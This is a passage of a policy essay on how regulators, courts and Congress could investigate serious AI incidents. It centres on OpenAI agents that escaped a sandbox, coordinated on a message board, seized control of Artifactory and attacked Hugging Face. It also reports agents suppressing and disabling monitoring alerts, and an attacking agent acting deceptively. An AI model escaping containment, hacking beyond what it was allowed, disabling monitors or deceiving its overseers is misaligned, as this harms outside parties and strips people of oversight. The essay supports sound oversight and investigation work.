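| Does the report ask for a cause? | No | No, though the office can add requirements | No |
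| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All three laws use the same computing threshold, and none requires reports about models below it. Developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less computing power, so a serious incident could involve a model that these laws don't cover.

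New York's form will have the same four items as California's (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). But New York's new office can write regulations, and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that these may require "post-critical safety incident information". That phrase could cover an analysis of management decisions if the office chooses to ask for one. It might, because the Department of Financial Services has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) expects that the department may try to take a similar lead on AI.

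Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits, starting in 2028 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier text of the law, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the auditor to explain any material deviation from the law's requirements "and its rationale", and to assess whether the company has given senior staff the authority to carry out those requirements. No other state law discussed here addresses organizational causes as directly.

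The auditor is only partly independent. The company chooses and pays the auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the company may restrict copying and note-taking. The company publishes the report with its own redactions, and the state also receives a redacted copy. The audit is annual and concerns compliance, so an auditor who arrived at OpenAI in December might look into the June 27 advice, but only if it seemed to break the law or the company's framework.

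California is also adding outside reviewers. Its new SB 813 requires a state agency to designate organizations that will assess the risks of new models, and AB 1405 will create a register of AI auditors by 2029 (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Neither sets up an investigation after an incident.

The state laws may not survive in their current form. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought New York's and California's could be prime targets.

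### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives its regulator much stronger powers. The act defines a serious incident by the harm that results, such as a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property, which leaves out near misses, as Sidhu and colleagues note. Its fixed reporting deadlines of two to 15 days apply to AI systems in high-risk uses. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay".

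Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and other information it needs to assess a developer's compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, with access to the source code if necessary, and appoint independent experts to help. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026), the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a developer up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

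The Commission could probably ask for the messages behind the June 27 advice, because the act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. That would give it more power to get evidence than METR, which had to accept the data OpenAI was willing to give it. But the Commission would be looking for a violation, and the act doesn't require it to publish an account of why an incident happened.

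It is also unclear whether the act applies to the incident. The act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers internal testing, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The incident happened during a test of OpenAI's agents, and the model that did most of the hacking was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release.

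The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, because OpenAI has released it to the public. The act's exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to mean planned trials, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents in a sandbox. If the lawyers are right, the EU would have the least authority over the tests in which companies switch off safeguards to see what their models can do.

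The Commission does not seem to think the exemption settles the matter. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On December 4 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US law against unfair and deceptive business practices and can compel both documents and testimony. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the FTC wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at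 other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

METR lacked these powers at OpenAI. The FTC could order the person who gave the June 27 advice to explain it under oath, but it might not want to. To prove deception, it needs to compare what a company told customers with what was true. An e-mail showing that executives knew their test environments were insecure would be valuable evidence, but the reason they hadn't fixed them, such as a staff shortage or a launch date, could be irrelevant to the case.

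The FTC usually keeps its investigations confidential, and many end in a settlement. If the FTC drops this one, the public may never learn what it found. FTC commissioners, like the NTSB's members, lost their protection from dismissal in the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling.

Criminal prosecutors would have a harder time. Johnson (2026) explains in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that the main federal hacking law requires intent to access a computer without authorization, and that in many of the recent incidents nobody had told the agents to break in.

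### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and later called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). His office also subpoenaed the company (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026). The reporting law may not have covered the attack, but Bonta had other powers to demand evidence about it.

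On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes two main claims. One is that OpenAI created a public nuisance by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which endangered the public. The other is that it made deceptive promises about safety. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

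To prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly", the state will probably need to establish what the company's staff and managers knew before the attack. That would include the message board that one team saw in May, the June 27 advice and the decision to resume testing on July 7. This lawsuit is therefore more likely than any of the reporting laws to uncover organizational causes.

OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

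At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm to children and dangerous advice from ChatGPT. Those cases could reveal decisions about launching and testing the chatbot, but they are less likely to reveal what happened in July.

### What a lawsuit can expose

Before a civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, send it written questions, and question witnesses under oath. This process, called discovery, can uncover e-mails, chat messages, drafts and minutes that a company would not publish voluntarily. Discovery in victims' lawsuits exposed BP's internal review of its managers.

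Much of the evidence produced in discovery stays private. Judges often approve orders restricting who can see confidential documents, and an AI company has good grounds to request one when the documents contain trade secrets or security details. The public also usually has no right to see documents that the two sides exchange but never file in court. A settlement can end the case before any witness explains the documents in public.

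OpenAI may also claim legal privilege over its outside experts' opinions, but the state could still ask the on-call staff what they knew and did on June 27.

The lawsuit may also make AI companies less candid. Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including its October report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. After a future incident, a company's lawyers might advise against admitting, as OpenAI did in August, that early signals "should have" triggered a response. Its engineers may also be more careful about what they tell investigators and which doubts they write down.

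This drawback seems acceptable for a serious incident when no other body can compel the evidence. Even without the threat of a lawsuit, OpenAI might have kept its staff's decisions out of METR's investigation.

### Congress

Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses without having to prove that anybody broke the law. They can ask why a company made a decision, as the House transportation committee did with Boeing's promise to Southwest Airlines.

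So far their work on AI incidents has been much less thorough. In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about plans for a Senate subcommittee to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Hawley asked 16 questions, set a deadline of October 1, and called OpenAI's reported failure to act on what it had discovered "reckless". A letter like this has no legal force unless a subpoena follows.

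The House Oversight Committee held a hearing on the AI hacks on December 2. Democrats promised to start investigating AI companies in January, when a new Congress begins. Republicans were more interested in whether agencies such as the FTC were using their existing powers. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, agreed with the Republicans on enforcement but also argued for looking at management. He told the committee that the incidents "trace back to human decisions", because people had designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and supervised the runs.

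A committee could publish a full account of those decisions, and its members have a political incentive to do so. But the majority party decides which companies to pursue and how hard, and the other party may dismiss the result, as Republicans did with the Boeing report. Committees also have few people who could interpret a thousand agent transcripts, so a good investigation would probably need help from outside experts such as METR.

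### What each of them provides

To find organizational causes, investigators need preserved evidence, witnesses who are required to answer questions, and technical access to the models. The public also needs a report that explains those causes.

| | Preservation of evidence | Compelled interviews | Technical access to models | Public causal report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Unredacted copies of published documents, for five years | No | No | No |
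| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Unredacted copies of published documents, for five years | No | No | No, unless new regulations require one |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Unredacted copies of published documents and, from 2028, audit reports | No | Only what an auditor reasonably needs | A redacted compliance audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation | It can demand information, but the rules for general-purpose models don't mention interviews | Yes | Not required |
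| FTC | Yes, once a company expects an investigation | Yes | Uncertain | Not required |
| State lawsuit | Yes, once a company expects to be sued | Yes | Possible by court order | No, though a trial can expose the causes |
| Congressional committee | Yes, for records under subpoena | Yes | Unlikely in practice | Possible, if the majority wants one |

The most urgent gap may be in preserving evidence, because investigators can't recover it once it is gone. OpenAI erased the agents' messages when it rebuilt Artifactory in early July, before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit over Hugging Face. None of the three state laws requires a company to save its logs and staff messages as soon as it discovers an incident. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that companies may need to preserve such records continuously, and warn that AI agents' memory systems may not keep enough for an investigator to trace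 what happened.

Existing powers are also split between authorities. The European Commission has the clearest right to examine a model, while the FTC, state attorneys general and Congress are better able to make an executive answer questions. None of them has to publish an explanation of why an incident happened, and only a congressional committee would normally try to produce one.

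## Proposals for an independent AI investigation body

In September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents, modeled on the NTSB. The proposed body could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved, and bring in outside experts such as METR. In a Guardian article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they wrote that, as far as they knew, the only people to have examined the Hugging Face incident "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". Their point holds for everything that happened inside OpenAI, though Hugging Face did examine its own systems without OpenAI's permission.

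Arnold and Llerena wanted the body to examine the company's conduct as well as the technical facts, so that it could identify organizational causes. To reassure AI companies, they proposed that investigations open only after clear triggers and stay limited to the incident, that the law protect some confidential information, and that one agency have priority so companies would not face several inquiries at once.

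### METR's access list

METR had proposed something narrower shortly after OpenAI admitted responsibility in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it. The main questions are what "motives" drove a model to misbehave, how those motives arose, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR thinks the researchers would need:

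- the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behavior in similar situations
- complete transcripts, or the test environments needed to reconstruct events
- interviews with staff
- permission to run classifiers (programs that sort text by its content) over the training data, for example to count similar incidents during training
- for the most thorough investigations, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behavior changes

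METR had only partial access in its investigation at OpenAI. It could not run the research model that led the attack, because OpenAI had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the online summary of METR's report, noted this restriction, and one argued that the law should require companies to accept investigations once an incident passes a certain severity.

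Full access would not guarantee that investigators find the cause. Anthropic searched its own training for the root cause of the biased reasoning that Claude Mythos 5 showed when it attacked a real target, but could not identify a single one. METR's list is designed mainly to explain the model. Its interviews could include managers, but nothing else on the list would show who approved a test or let it continue.

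### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026, would create a national incident reporting system. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) counts any loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident. California's law counts it only if it kills or injures someone, so the federal bill would be much more likely to cover the Hugging Face attack. The company would have 72 hours to report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

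Representative Houchin, a cosponsor of the bill, said that the escape of OpenAI's agents was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to a release from the Office of Rep. Trahan. But as introduced, the bill specified little about a report's contents beyond the date, why the incident qualified and whether it involved internal use of the model. It also gave the Under Secretary no subpoena power. Under the bill, the government would have learned that the agents had escaped, but probably nothing about the advice on June 27 to let the run continue.

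The bill would also override parts of the state laws. An earlier draft from June would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Roll Call, 2026). Illinois would then lose the state provision that comes closest to addressing organizational causes, an audit of whether senior staff have enough authority to carry out the law.

H.R. 9477, a House bill on incident reports, would let the Secretary of Commerce investigate and issue subpoenas, according to PolicyRisk. An investigator with those powers could ask about June 27. However, anyone who answered would be giving information to the same authority that could fine the company after a hearing.

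Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would address the loss of evidence. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), it would require companies to report incidents, preserve forensic records, and maintain a way to shut their models down.

Senator Mark Warner proposed an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board in the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026). The board would sit inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its listed duties include working out how to test for dangerous capabilities and developing best practices, but not investigating accidents. Companies could report incidents to the institute voluntarily.

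The bipartisan proposal of November 2026 for a cyber and AI review board, reported by DiMolfetta, is closer in form to what Arnold and Llerena want. Combining the two subjects makes sense because the Hugging Face incident was both a hack and a failure to control AI. A board created by Congress would also be harder to abolish than the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members DHS removed with a memo. But that board had no subpoena power, and a successor without it would again depend on companies' willingness to answer questions.

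### What would start an investigation

The new body should be able to investigate near misses. The agents' message board that an OpenAI team saw in late May had not yet harmed anyone outside the company, and an investigation then might have prevented the July attack. Warner's bill has a suitable definition, which covers any event that "materially increases the risk" of an AI system endangering life, health, property or the environment, but the bill applies it only to voluntary reports.

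A trigger this broad would produce many reports, so the body would need to choose which to investigate. Companies would have a few days to report, and Capitol Releases describes a June 2026 bill that set the limit at seven. The body would open a full investigation when the harm was serious, the same problem had occurred before, or the company could not explain why its safeguards had failed. It should publish these criteria and give reasons when it turns down a serious case. One of the better complaints about the Cyber Safety Review Board was that it lacked such criteria.

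### Evidence the body would need

Companies would have to preserve evidence before anyone knew how serious an incident was. The law could require a company to copy the affected system before repairing it whenever staff find that an agent has gained unauthorized control, so that evidence is not lost, as the messages on Artifactory were.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation, and information about the tools an agent used. Their scheme borrows from a method for classifying aviation accidents that has separate levels for organizational influences and unsafe supervision. But their three categories of cause are the agent's design and training, its task and surroundings, and its errors of reasoning. A company that kept only these records could explain an agent's behavior and still have no record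 of why a manager approved the test.

The duty should therefore cover staff messages, schedules and approval records. A company that automatically deleted chats after 30 days would have lost the June 27 discussion by the time OpenAI reached its agreement with METR on July 29. The duty should also cover the weights of every model involved. OpenAI's encrypted copy of its research model may satisfy a duty to preserve the weights, but it is of little use to an investigator who can't run it.

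Subpoenas and compulsory interviews matter because the people who know most may have the strongest reasons to stay silent. The two remote operators who had watched Cruise's car never spoke to Quinn Emanuel. But investigators also need to know what to ask for, and in the Boeing case a whistleblower told them. The June draft of the FRONTIER Act would have protected whistleblowers across the industry, but the bill introduced in July left out that provision.

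Rerunning the models would also help investigate organizational causes. If agents repeatedly escape from a copy of the original test, managers could probably have discovered the danger with a small trial. Searching the training data could show how often agents had used message boards before late May. If they had done so hundreds of times and staff had seen it, that would be much stronger evidence of normalized deviance than the few employee remarks now public.

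### What it could examine

The law should explicitly allow investigators to examine launch decisions, staffing, deadlines and the work of regulators. Otherwise a company could argue that these have nothing to do with a software failure. Cruise's two outside firms stayed within their instructions and did not ask why managers had put cars with that software on the road.

Arnold and Llerena's proposal to limit an investigation to the incident is reasonable if it stops officials from searching through everything a company does. It would be harmful if it also limited how far back they could look. Uber removed the second operator nearly five months before the Tempe crash, and NASA had accepted foam loss for two decades before the Columbia accident. Investigators should be able to go back as far as they can trace a cause.

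### Witnesses and courts

Engineers are more likely to be frank if their employer cannot punish them and their statements do not appear in a lawsuit. The body could promise confidentiality, as the Columbia board did, and look for documents that support each important statement so that readers do not have to rely on anonymous testimony.

The body's report and its interviews should be inadmissible in civil suits, but existing e-mails and logs should remain available to courts. Otherwise, a company could keep an embarrassing e-mail out of a lawsuit by handing it to the body. H.R. 9477 makes roughly the right distinction. According to PolicyRisk, the bill would protect materials a company created solely to prepare its report from use in criminal and administrative cases as well as civil ones.

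### Money, appointments and publication

The investigation body should be separate from the Commerce Department. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would license the organizations that check AI companies and could suspend a dangerous model. If one of those organizations missed a problem, Commerce's supervision might be among the causes. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation partly to avoid this kind of conflict.

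The Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act would also be a weak choice to lead investigations, because the Secretary of Commerce would make the appointment without Senate confirmation and the bill provides no money. Congress could instead create a board with members from both parties, staggered terms and its own budget. The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling probably means that a president could still fire the members, so career staff and published votes would have to help protect the board's independence. The budget would have to pay for computing as well as people, since METR's analysis of one week of activity used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models.

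The body should decide what to publish. Companies could ask it to remove trade secrets or details that would help hackers, but not criticism, and the body should state in its report what kind of information it removed. The body should also publish the basic facts within weeks. If it took as long as the NTSB did to investigate the Tempe crash, the company might have replaced its models several times before the report came out. METR acknowledges that the full investigation it wants could take months, and suggests narrower initial investigations to establish basic facts sooner.

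### June 27 to July 7 at OpenAI

These powers would let an investigator examine the ten days in which OpenAI's staff let a run continue, found that agents had taken control of Artifactory, and restarted the evaluations. Some of the records below may not exist, but the investigator could at least find out whether they do.

| Question | Whom to ask | Records that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the run not need to stop on June 27, and who accepted that advice? | The on-call staff and whoever was in charge of the run | The alert, the on-call chat, and the rules for stopping a run |
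| Did the on-call staff know about the message board seen in May? | The on-call staff and the team that saw it | The team's messages and any report it filed |
| How many similar alerts had staff handled, and with what result? | The responders' manager | The queue of alerts for May and June |
| What did responders tell the leaders on July 5? | Those leaders, and the responders from June 27 | Briefing notes and the log of the outage |
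| Who approved the July 7 restart, and did anyone ask for more time? | The person who approved it and the security staff | The approval, earlier drafts of the restart plan, and messages about it |
| Did any release or training schedule depend on the results? | The managers of Astra and of the research model | Launch calendars and progress reports |
| Why did the automated monitors not cover these evaluations? | The head of monitoring and whoever set its budget | Monitoring plans and refused requests for staff or computing |
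| When did the Safety and Security Committee hear about any of this? | Its members and the executives who brief them | Minutes and briefing papers |

The remedy would depend on the answers. If the staff had closed dozens of similar alerts without harm, they may have come to see message boards as normal, and OpenAI would need to review problems it had learned to tolerate. If they wanted to stop the run but thought only the researchers could do so, the problem was authority, and OpenAI's new rule on pausing after the most severe alerts would help. The rule might help less if the staff were under a deadline, because a manager in a hurry could press them to decide that an alert was false.

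The investigator could also rerun the restart in a sealed copy of the rebuilt system. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of OpenAI resuming its evaluations. If they escaped as quickly from the copy, a closely watched one-day trial beforehand would probably have shown that the repair had failed. Since that trial would have taken very little effort, the investigator would want to know whether anyone had suggested it.

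The investigation might also clear the managers, for example by finding that the June alert looked like hundreds of harmless ones and that nobody was under unusual pressure. Publishing that finding would be fairer to OpenAI's staff than the present situation, in which outsiders know about the advice but not the reasons for it.

### Objections from the companies

AI companies have good reasons to protect their trade secrets. A model's raw reasoning could help competitors copy the model, and stolen weights could let hackers run it without its safeguards. A government office that collected such material from every leading company would be an obvious target for spies.

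Investigators can avoid much of this risk by examining the weights and training data on the company's own computers. METR read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts under such an arrangement. Trade secrets are also a poor reason to withhold most of the evidence about managers, since details such as who approved a restart do not help anyone build a model.

The objection that investigations would make companies less open is harder to answer. Protecting reports from lawsuits would help, as would leniency for people who come forward early. In US aviation, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. AI engineers could have a similar system for near misses.

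Some managers would put less in writing if they expected a subpoena. Investigators can partly deal with this by treating a missing record as a finding, much as the NTSB did when Boeing could produce no paperwork for the door plug. Some managers would still be less candid, but I expect that would harm the public less than the present system, in which companies decide whether to explain their decisions at all.

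Another fair complaint is that AI lacks agreed standards. Aviation has detailed rules for certifying a plane, but AI companies are still working out how to test an agent safely, so an investigator might criticize a decision that most of the industry would have made. Warner's board could eventually help by developing best practices. Until then, investigators could compare a company's conduct with its own written rules, its staff's warnings, and its competitors' practices. The Cyber Safety Review Board used the last method when it showed that Google had defenses that Microsoft lacked. Investigators also don't have to prove negligence to find an organizational cause.

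### Objections about capacity and politics

The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents at four companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Investigating all of them as thoroughly as the Columbia accident would be impossible, and probably wasteful. A small body might manage a few full investigations a year and look for patterns in the remaining reports. A serious incident might still go uninvestigated, as SolarWinds did.

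Few people can analyze how an advanced model behaves, and AI companies can pay them far more than a government agency can. The body could hire METR or academic researchers for the technical work, as Arnold and Llerena suggest. This would also make METR more independent, because its access would no longer depend on the company's goodwill. Investigators do not need to know how to train a model to find out who set a deadline, so people who have investigated airlines or refineries could do much of the organizational work.

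Those experts will increasingly need AI to read the evidence. One of the AI agents that read transcripts for METR failed to make clear that an attacking agent had acted deceptively. METR then had another AI agent review the case, according to the METR footnote quoted under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. The second agent suggested that the first analysis might have *overstated* the concern, partly because the attacker had approval from the other agents on the message board. In a post reproduced by The Code, one of the investigators said that they had no strong reason to expect deliberate sabotage from the AIs helping them, but that such incidents would probably get harder to understand.

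Using models from several developers would reduce the risk that the AI reading the evidence shares the faults of the AI under investigation. Investigators could also hide known examples of deception among the transcripts to see how many the AI readers miss. The unreliability of AI readers is a less severe problem when investigating organizational causes, because a few people can read ten days of messages between an on-call team and its managers, at least while humans still write them.

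Political interference is the objection I find hardest to answer. A president could use the body against a disfavored company, or protect a friendly one by leaving seats empty. Published criteria would make either abuse easier to see, and a body that couldn't fine anyone would be less useful for punishing a company. Neither safeguard would force a president to appoint members, and the Cyber Safety Review Board has had none since January 2025.

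There is some support in both parties. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that seven of the 26 founding members of a new House caucus on AI safety are Republicans, although the White House opposes regulating AI. The caucus cited polling in which 43 percent of voters trusted neither party to manage AI properly. This distrust is a reason to give the job to a body that neither party controls, but it does not make such a body easier to create.

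### Three ways to organize it

Congress could create a permanent body, appoint a temporary board after each disaster, or rely on government-accredited private investigators. The June draft of the FRONTIER Act shows how the private option might work. Large AI companies would hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The July bill kept outside audits and would require the largest companies to retain a licensed organization for continuous assessment.

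| | Permanent federal body | Temporary board | Accredited private investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can start at once | Loses time to appointments and setting up | Can start at once if they already work with the company |
| Access to evidence | Subpoenas, if Congress grants them | Depends on who creates the board | Depends on the contract and the terms of the license |
| Expertise | Has to compete with AI companies for staff | Can borrow leading experts for a single case | Often strong |
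| Main conflict of interest | Pressure from the president or Congress | Ties to whoever appoints it | Payment by the company |
| Memory of earlier cases | Good | Poor | Good, but often confidential |

A temporary board suits a rare disaster that needs unusual expertise. It works poorly for near misses, because governments rarely appoint a board when nobody has been hurt. It would also start work after companies had begun repairing their systems, so evidence could be lost unless another law already required companies to keep it.

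Private auditors would know the company's systems before anything went wrong, which could save weeks. But an auditor who had approved the company's precautions would be a bad choice to investigate why they failed, since the audit might have been at fault. A company that could choose its own investigator would also have a reason to pick a lenient one, even from an approved list.

The best arrangement is probably a small permanent body that chooses its own accredited investigators for technical work and pays them from public funds. The body would control the subpoenas, the scope and the final report. Any firm that had audited the company could give evidence but should not work on the investigation.
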